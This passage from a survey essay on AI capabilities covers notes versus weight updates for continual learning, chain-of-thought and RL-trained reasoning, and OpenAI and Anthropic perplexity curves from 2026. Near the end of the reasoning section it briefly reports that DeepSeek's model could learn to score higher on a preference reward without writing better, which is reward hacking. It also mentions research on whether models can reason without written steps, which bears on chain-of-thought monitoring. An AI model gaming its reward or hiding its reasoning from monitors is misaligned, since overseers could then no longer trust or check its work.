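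Nested Learning, which Behrouz, Meisam Razaviyayn, Zhong and Mirrokni published in 2025, extends the idea to a whole model. Their demonstration network, Hope, has a chain of blocks that learn at different speeds. One might update every few tokens, another every few hundred, and another every few thousand. The slow blocks preserve what the fast ones overwrite as they adapt, much as the neocortex is thought to do for the hippocampus. Hope predicted text better than transformers of similar size and was better at finding information in long texts. Those comparisons used models of around a billion weights or fewer, hundreds of times smaller than the largest models. Nobody has published a test comparing either design with a frontier model that has a long context window and a file of notes.

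### What long windows can do

A language model may not use all of a text that fits in its context window. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. Models did best when that document came first or last. In some cases, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with the documents than without them. Later models are much better at finding a single sentence in a long text.

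Models still have difficulty keeping track of something that changes. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) compares several ways of giving a model its history, including putting all of it in the context window. With a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, 61–66% of answers were a wrong value planted to catch systems that had lost track, both with the full history and with three of the other methods. The remaining methods produced the planted value less often, but mainly because they rarely produced a plausible answer at all. When a stronger model answered instead, the 61–66% rate changed by only one to three percentage points for the full history and for two methods that retrieve parts of it. Such a small change is one sign of a bottleneck, which here is keeping track of what is current.

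*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) distinguishes between having a fact and using it. In 55 hard episodes, the system's retrieved notes contained the latest correct value, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Better retrieval hardly changed this. Even with a clean and complete transcript, an agent left up to half of the relevant facts unused when an episode involved several.

### Learning from one task to the next

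*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether systems improve with experience. Each of its six tasks is a series of related problems with a hidden pattern that a system can discover only by working on them. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews with cryptic column names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and gets a higher reward for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

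Asawa and colleagues ran every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting from nothing on each problem. Their measure, normalised gain, is the improvement due to experience divided by the most that was possible:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it gains 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best result, 25.4%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the context window. The table compares this method with notes that the model keeps for itself.

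| Model | Gain with the whole history in the window (%) | Gain with the model's own notes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 7.8 ± 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 9.4 ± 3.0 |

The results of Asawa and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the plain window beats dedicated memory systems. With Gemini, notes did slightly better than the window, and with GPT-5.4 a commercial memory product, Mem0, matched it at 20.2%. Notes did not reliably save money, since a run with Sonnet cost $31.50 with notes and $30.40 with the full history. The series also contain only tens of problems, so a long window can hold much of the history, and the test provides little evidence about an assistant that has a year of work to remember.

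Even the best system showed almost no learning on three of the six tasks. In a task about disease outbreaks, experts had confirmed that the pattern was learnable, but the systems seemed to follow misleading correlations. The best system had its past cases in its context window, so lack of storage can't explain why it failed to learn the pattern from them. These models date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better.

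Past experience also helps only if it is relevant. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built series of coding, research and language tasks in which later tasks could reuse earlier solutions, and compared them with ordinary series, where this wasn't guaranteed. Good and bad memory designs performed similarly on the ordinary series, where gains were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has five domains of 100 linked subtasks each, found that working through tasks in sequence usually helps, though how much varies widely between models and domains.

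*SCLATE* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It tested ten set-ups on ten models over 346 rounds of work, and every set-up with a memory beat the same system without one, for every model. But adding a separate memory product to the agent's built-in notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

### When notes go wrong

If the accountant's firm changes its balance sheet format again in June, an assistant with the old format in its notes will do the job wrong, while one with no notes might ask which format to use.

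*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm done by outdated notes. An agent had to choose a tool for each job, and partway through, the tool that had worked stopped working. After the change, an agent that only added to its notes succeeded 21% of the time, an agent with no notes 31%, and an agent that withdrew contradicted notes 95%. The agent was a fixed program, used to keep a language model's randomness out of the results, so the experiment shows how outdated notes do harm but not how often they would harm a real assistant.

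Zhou and colleagues also give a condition under which notes do more harm than good. If an agent comes across an outdated note in half of cases and follows it in 60% of those, it makes errors in 30% of all cases. It would then do better without notes unless the correct ones help in more than 30% of cases.

Their system decides which notes to withdraw by tracking how often each one succeeds or fails. A note with s successes and f failures has a reliability of (s + 1) / (s + f + 2), and the system drops it if this falls below 0.3. By this rule alone, a note with ten successes would survive 24 failures, so the system also drops a note when about a third or fewer of its recent outcomes are successes. In a separate test on changing user preferences, the repaired memory did much better than one that kept everything, but over the whole run it did no better than having no memory.

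Outdated memory can also lower the performance of real language models. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested how well GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could navigate a simulated space where some of the hazards in its memory had changed. The model succeeded in 14.4% of runs when it relied on the outdated memory and in 28.8% with no memory.

Replacing old notes is risky because agents can lose information they still need. *AMBER* (2026) compares web agents that rewrite their notes with agents that only add to them. When the website rejected an action, the rewriting agents still had the rejection in their notes one step later, but only 25.6% had it after two steps and 0.8% after five. They repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added notes.

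Summarising can also make a model perform worse. In *Useful memories become faulty*, Zhang gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to puzzles from ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and had it repeatedly condense them into general lessons. With these lessons, it failed 54% of the puzzles it had previously solved without any memory. The full paper, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), compares condensing the solutions all at once with condensing them in batches. The same solutions produced different lessons depending on the schedule. An agent that kept selected raw records and wrote no lessons did at least as well as any that condensed.

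Dating and ranking notes helps less than one might expect. In *StaleBench* (2026), two set-ups always ranked the same note first, yet the accuracy of their final answers differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another when the notes didn't show dates. The outdated notes lower in the list were still in the context window. A change can also make other notes wrong without contradicting them. If a client moves to another country, for example, its tax rules, currency and filing dates may all change. *MEME* tested six memory systems on such knock-on effects, and they scored 2.9% on average. Only an agent that kept its notes in files and ran on Claude Opus 4.7 made progress.

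### How far notes can replace learning in the weights

A model with fixed weights can retain what it learns by keeping notes. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent faced unfamiliar interactive puzzles and kept everything it learned in a folder of notes and small programs. Programs are useful notes because the agent can run them to check whether they still work. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) also finds that checking helps in business tasks. With three recent models, agents that checked a lesson against the environment before saving it earned more reward at lower cost.

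Moving knowledge out of the weights doesn't remove the conflict between learning new things and keeping old ones. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent do several kinds of code repair and save useful instructions. With one shared memory, instructions for one kind of repair interfered with others, and the agent did slightly worse than one that never updated its memory. Keeping a separate memory for each kind of repair raised the average score by 0.063. Separate memories apply one of the three remedies for catastrophic forgetting, adding capacity, to text.

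Text is more practical than weights because people can read it and an agent can delete one wrong line, whereas a wrong fact in the weights is hard to find and remove. Learning in the weights wouldn't settle which facts are out of date either, because a model trained on the format used in June would still need to notice when it changed. Most failures of note-keeping agents are failures to judge what is current or relevant, or to act on it, so they are weak evidence that these agents need to learn in their weights instead.

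The argument for storing memory in a model's weights is stronger for abilities that are hard to write down as notes. A client's preferred format takes one line to record, but an experienced auditor's sense that a set of accounts looks wrong probably comes from thousands of cases, and nobody has shown that a page of lessons can pass it on. If it can't, the alternative to changing the weights is to keep the cases in the context window, which eventually runs out of room.

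The evidence so far supports notes and long context windows as a good substitute for lasting memory of facts, but it is unclear whether they can also substitute for practice. To settle this, researchers would still need to compare the same model on the same series of jobs over months of work, once with notes and once with weight updates. Continual Learning Bench left out methods that update weights, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists combining notes with weight updates among the open challenges.

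## Experiments on reasoning

In 2019 Bengio believed that deep learning had mastered fast, intuitive thought but not the slow kind. Three years later a group at Google got much better multi-step reasoning from existing language models by changing only the prompt.

### Asking for the working

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested models on new problems after showing them eight solved ones in the prompt. The solved problems gave only final answers in the standard version and also showed the working in the other. One question asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. After the answer-only examples, the model replied 27. After the examples with working, it wrote that 23 − 20 is 3 and 3 + 6 is 9, and answered 9.

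The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps each.

| Model | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion weights | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM, 62 billion weights | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion weights | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Codex | 19.7 | 63.1 |

The weights were the same in both columns, and eight examples are far too few to teach a model subtraction or the meaning of "half as many". The largest models must therefore have already had the separate skills, and the prompt got them to use those skills one after another. PaLM is clearer evidence of this than GPT-3, because OpenAI had probably already trained this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions.

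Wei and colleagues also tested whether the model simply benefits from writing more tokens before it answers. They had it write a row of dots, one for each character in the equation it needed, and it did about as well as with no steps. To test whether the steps only help the model recall relevant knowledge, they had it write its working after the answer, and again it did no better. The steps help only when the answer can build on them, as one would expect if written tokens hold intermediate results for a network with a fixed number of layers.

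The benefit of written working also depended on the number of steps. On problems with a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without working. On a set with several operations, working raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. Working also helped the model solve longer problems than those in its examples. After seeing how to join the last letters of two-word names, it got 95% of three-word names and 63% of four-word names right, while with the answer-only prompt it failed on the longer names.

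The smallest PaLM model gained nothing from chain-of-thought prompting. Small models wrote fluent steps that didn't follow from one another, and larger models still often misread the question. When Wei and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from LaMDA, another Google model, 46% contained only a small slip and 54% a serious error of understanding or coherence. Adding a calculator raised the largest PaLM's accuracy only from 56.9% to 58.6%, so arithmetic was not the main remaining problem.

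### Rewarding answers that pass a check

A prompt can bring out only what a model already does fairly readily. Developers wanted to make good reasoning more frequent, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks let them do so without writing out model solutions by hand. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model trained this way, in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the procedure:

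1. Take 32 questions and have the model write 16 answers to each, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
2. Check every answer automatically. For mathematics, a program compares the final number with the correct one. For code, it runs the submitted program on test cases.
3. Score each answer against the other 15 to the same question.
4. Adjust the weights so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely, while limiting how far the model can move at once.
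5. Repeat with new questions. DeepSeek did this 10,400 times.

The comparison in the third step uses the formula

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof that methods of this family can't make progress when the starting model never produces a correct answer.

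DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero for putting its working and answer in the required places, but not for using particular methods to solve a problem. During training, R1-Zero nevertheless began to write longer answers, check its work and try alternatives. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, the score of DeepSeek's model rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when DeepSeek combined several of the model's answers to each question. Guo and colleagues concluded that models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning" after pretraining, and that the key to unlocking it is hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power.

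### What the training adds

If the potential was already there, perhaps the training only made the model more consistent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving the model many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

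pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an untrained model solves each of two test problems 2% of the time. Training raises its success rate on the first problem to 60% but lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 30% on average and the untrained one 2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model can't score above 50%, while the untrained one averages 99%.

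Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the models they were trained from caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. A base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. In one experiment, further training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% while the 256-attempt score fell.

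With so many attempts, a model could reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the model's reasoning on the hardest problems. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one correct answer with correct reasoning, as did five of six from AIME 2024. Passing programming tests by luck is much harder, and the pattern on those was the same.

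Later studies have supported Yue and colleagues on similar tasks. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the gain came from learning to format answers properly, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied where reinforcement learning makes a difference, using Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on 120 AIME problems. Training raised the model's single-attempt score from 10.0% to 19.3%, but with 256 attempts the base and trained models both solved about 61% of the problems. They then had the base model write the answers, using the trained model's next token only where the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens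 and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

These few tokens had a large effect because everything written afterwards builds on them. The mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain. Making the base model write "Wait" at fixed places cut its score by more than half, to 4.5%, so knowing when to stop and check is a skill that the word alone doesn't supply. With 256 attempts the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, more than the trained model, so training had added useful choices even though it also made answers less varied.

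In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning began. Their problems used an invented number system to keep the model from relying on ordinary arithmetic. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result, which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits undoing the operations one at a time. Models that had seen only one method levelled off at 50–60% on longer problems, while a model that had seen both learned when to use each and reached at least 95%. Reinforcement learning improved the methods and the choice between them, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method appear.

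The best evidence on the other side comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained a small model from scratch on a toy language, so they knew everything it had seen. The language's rules replace short strings with single letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to make one replacement at a time on the hard problems. Before reinforcement learning, it solved nothing on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. Afterward, 16 attempts were often enough. It had learned to merge replacements, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", which no example had shown it.

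Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. The trained model also used a shortcut that its training had never required, correctly in 7 of 9 cases. But before training, the model already solved 39 of the 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fit within the limit. It lacked a shorter route for the harder ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether training can supply the logic for a problem that the model couldn't solve with unlimited room. Finding short routes is still valuable, as when mathematicians turn a long derivation into a lemma and then cite it instead of repeating the derivation.

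Models find new combinations of skills harder when the tasks differ more. In *OMEGA* (2025), training often raised accuracy on individual mathematical skills above 69%, but the models mostly failed when a problem required two of those skills. They scored near zero when a problem needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports weak transfer to tasks that need an unseen skill, and only modest gains when familiar problems appear in ordinary prose.

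Much of the disagreement is about what counts as something a model can already do. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually write almost any proof by chance. Yue and colleagues count a model as able to solve a problem if it succeeds within a few hundred or a thousand attempts. That is a reasonable threshold for research, but someone using the model wants the right answer the first time. They also found that training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning improved its results at every number of attempts. So models can learn new methods from data, but the evidence that rewards alone can produce them comes mostly from toy problems.

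### The Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles

Some researchers doubted that models trained this way were reasoning at all. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 10 need 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping two groups of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom.

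Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. The versions without long reasoning did better on easy puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium ones, and both failed on hard ones however much computation they had. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy fell sharply beyond about eight disks, and the models then used fewer tokens. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

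Two objections followed within weeks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the test confused reasoning with writing long lists. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, that is more than 300,000 tokens, far more than these models could produce in one answer. In a preliminary test, several models did very well on 15 disks when asked instead for a short program that prints the solution. The other objection is that some of the river puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, so models were marked wrong for not solving impossible puzzles.

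The objection about the river puzzles holds up well. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the test with only solvable versions, and models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. The objection about length is only partly right. A ten-disk solution would need about 10,000 tokens, well within the models' limits, and the same paper found that models still had trouble at around eight disks even when they could work in stages. The program is also weak evidence of reasoning, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks.

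Rare errors on single moves explain much of the remaining failures. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it finishes 255 moves without a mistake 77% of the time, 1,023 moves 36% of the time, and 32,767 moves practically never. The accuracy per move is the same throughout, but the results look like a sudden collapse in reasoning. In late 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues avoided this by checking each move. They gave a small OpenAI model the rule for choosing a move and had several copies vote on one move at a time. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

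The puzzles therefore show a weakness in carrying out a long procedure exactly, which a voting scheme or a program can make up for. They show much less about whether a model can work out the procedure itself. There don't seem to be published scores for the newest models on all four puzzles, so it is hard to say how much further they get before failing.

### Changing familiar problems

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, also at Apple, had already tried the kind of altered questions that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, called GSM-Symbolic, so they could vary the names and numbers. Scores fell somewhat when they did this, and much more when they added an irrelevant detail, for instance that some of the fruit in a counting problem was smaller than average. One such detail cut accuracy by up to 65% because models subtracted the small fruit.

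Most of the effect was specific to weaker models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Among the models it tested, only GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, collapsed when irrelevant text was present. The stronger models performed well under most changes of wording and layout.

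Part of the original effect may have been a statistical artefact. A model that scores 90 on one set of a hundred problems could easily score 85 on an equally hard set by chance, and larger numbers can make a problem harder for anyone. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined the results with appropriate significance tests and found that the effect of changing names and numbers disappeared for five models. It covers only older open models with fewer than 30 billion weights, but one would expect older and smaller models to memorise the most.

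Tools don't always help. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that, of the methods it compared, having the model write a program to solve each problem was the least robust to changes in names and numbers. If the model misreads the question, the computer will still carry out the wrong calculation, whereas a model that reasons in words may notice the mistake.

Harder problems still reveal weaknesses in models' reasoning. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) rewrote mathematics competition problems by renaming variables, moving them to a different subject, adding distracting facts or typing errors, or removing a necessary premise. Frontier models lost accuracy on some of these versions. The competition's organisers were looking for problems that cause models to fail, so the results show that such problems exist but not how common they are. A model that relied on memory alone would fail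 on most altered problems, and current models don't. They seem to use general methods that sometimes fail.

### Whether reasoning was a bottleneck

The PaLM scores on GSM8K are nearly a clear example of a bottleneck. Growing the model from 8 to 540 billion weights raised its score from 4.9% to 17.9% when it gave only the answer, and from 4.1% to 56.9% when it wrote out its steps. The largest model had knowledge and skill that it could barely use without working in steps. The smallest gained nothing from writing steps, so something else limited its score. Reasoning therefore became the bottleneck only once pretraining had made models good enough at the individual steps.

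Repeated attempts can partly substitute for reinforcement learning. Without any such training, Qwen3-4B solved about 61% of the AIME problems at least once in 256 attempts. If a program can recognise the right answer, a developer can sample many attempts instead of improving the model's reasoning. Without a checker, nobody knows which of the 256 answers is right. Training is therefore most useful for tasks where answers are hard to check, although the training itself requires tasks that are easy to check.

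DeepSeek's results show how far the gains spread. After R1-Zero, the company built R1 in stages, and Guo and colleagues report scores for each. The table gives percentage scores for the model before and after a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, and for the finished model, which was also trained on general conversation and human preferences.

| Test | Before | After reasoning stage | Finished R1 |
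|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 39.6 | 44.6 | 49.2 |
| IF-Eval (following exact instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
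| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

The reasoning stage helped most in mathematics and on exam questions. Some of the gain in mathematics and software repair only returned the model to R1-Zero's level, because the earlier stage had made its writing more readable but its reasoning somewhat worse. The reasoning stage made little difference to following instructions and handling general requests, where most of the improvement came from later training on those tasks.

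Wei and colleagues found a similar boundary in 2022 using prompts alone. Prompting PaLM to write out its steps raised its accuracy from 80.5% to 95.4% on judging whether statements about sport were plausible, which often takes two facts and an inference. On everyday common-sense questions, PaLM gained less than two percentage points and GPT-3 lost six. More careful steps don't help much if the answer depends on one piece of knowledge.

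Better reasoning thus led to much progress in subjects with clear right answers, and AI systems have since solved long-open problems in mathematics. For other tasks, a shortage of reliable checks seems to have limited training. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software repairs because the tests took so long to run, and R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering. For writing, the reward had to come from another model that predicts which answer people would prefer. DeepSeek used that reward only in the last 400 steps of training, because with more of it the model could learn to score higher without writing better.

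## Prediction quality across generations of models

Every gain from reasoning training began with a base model that already predicted text well. Some researchers conclude that prediction is the central ability and that other abilities improve with it. This is the strongest current argument that language modelling determines when general intelligence arrives. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published numbers that people can use to test it.

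### Scaling laws and early surprises

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes. They found that log-perplexity falls smoothly, following a power law, as developers add weights, data or computing power. Ten times the computing power lowered it by about 11%. Such a law has no floor, although nobody could predict real text perfectly. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that does have one:

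log-perplexity = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Doubling both N and D takes four times the computing power and lowers the result only to about 1.89.

Scaling laws let developers plan an expensive training run from a set of cheap ones. They don't predict what a model with a given log-perplexity will be able to do, and OpenAI learned what GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do by building them.

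GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and was trained only to predict web text. When OpenAI put "TL;DR:" after a news article, the model wrote a summary, though it was hardly better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It could also translate a little French into English, even though OpenAI had tried to remove foreign-language pages from the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

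GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights. With a few dozen solved addition problems in its prompt, it got all the two-digit problems right and 80% of the three-digit ones. A version with 13 billion weights, trained on the same amount of text, got only about half of the two-digit problems right. OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found 17, so the model can't have memorized most of its answers.

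Comparing the two sizes of GPT-3 is nearly a controlled experiment, because little except the size of the network changed. The larger model predicted text better and was also better at arithmetic, as one would expect if a good predictor has to reproduce the process that generated the text. But web text contains many sums, summaries and translations to learn from, so these results are weaker evidence about abilities that people seldom demonstrate in writing.

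### OpenAI's measurements

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI computes the figure on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training. Pachocki wants AI developers to agree on limits, based partly on this measure, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

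Pachocki links particular values to particular abilities. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, in the Free Press Journal, gives the value of 0.76 and the range he expects next.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the true next token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of a chain of thought |
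| Below 0.80 (2026 models) | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 (an upgraded model) | 47% | Answers to long-open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 (expected next) | 50–51% | New abilities that he can't yet name |

The probabilities follow from the first column. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that OpenAI's figure averages natural logarithms. The average probability is therefore e^(−0.91), or 40%, for GPT-4 and e^(−0.76), or 47%, for the upgraded model. This is a geometric mean, so a few tokens to which the model gave very low probabilities lower it a lot.

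The advantage of seven percentage points compounds from token to token. Over 100 tokens of code, a difference of 0.15 per token adds up to 15, so the better model assigns the whole passage about 3.3 million (e^15) times the probability that GPT-4 would.

GPT-3.5 could already hold a fluent conversation at 0.99, so fluent language seems to have stopped holding models back around 2022. The gains from later falls were mostly not in language in the narrow sense. If Pachocki is right about prediction, he has shown that pretraining is central as a way of building many abilities at once.

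METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the series two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate. The later line covers less than a year of releases, so its slope could still change a good deal.

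### Better models without better prediction, 2023–2025

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the chart shows little difference in prediction between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Yet OpenAI's models improved greatly over those years. On a capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-5.2 scored 153. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

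This is close to a natural experiment, because prediction barely changed while OpenAI changed much else, above all by adding reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. If prediction had been the bottleneck, the index should hardly have moved.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that log-perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese outlet IT之家 reports his figures for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

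| Model | Trained to reason at length | Log-perplexity | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same log-perplexity, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 predicts better than any of the others but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit on log-perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points above GPT-4o, which suggests that better prediction also helped, perhaps along with newer fine-tuning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same log-perplexity but score 130, 133 and 140.

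Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity. He includes this in a list of the measure's weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes.

Epoch AI estimates that the best models have improved by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found that progress sped up on three of them, with separate trends for reasoning and other models fitting the data best. Those three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before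 reasoning models. The comparison between reasoning and other models may therefore overstate how much reasoning training improved performance on work that is hard to check.

At nearly the same time, developers also let models use more computation when answering, did more reinforcement learning, and had models write out long reasoning. The experiment separates the effects of these changes from those of pretraining, but not from one another.

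Prediction can still be important despite the flat years. According to Pachocki, GPT-4's proficiency at using a chain of thought prompted OpenAI to train for it. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that the smallest version of PaLM gained nothing from writing out steps, while larger versions did. Reasoning training may have needed a certain quality of prediction to produce its gains, even if prediction was not what limited OpenAI's models between 2023 and 2025.

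### The 2026 acceleration

In Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, pretraining at OpenAI began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The most striking evidence that this mattered comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. Pachocki says that after it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. OpenAI's earlier models already had plenty of reasoning training, so that training was evidently not enough by itself. But an upgrade usually brings newer reinforcement learning as well as a new base model, so one can't credit the whole change to better prediction.

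The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's newest internal model, from November 2026, also has much lower log-perplexity than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, and is clearly more capable. Better prediction seems to directly bring some reasoning ability, since Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that the ability to reason without written steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

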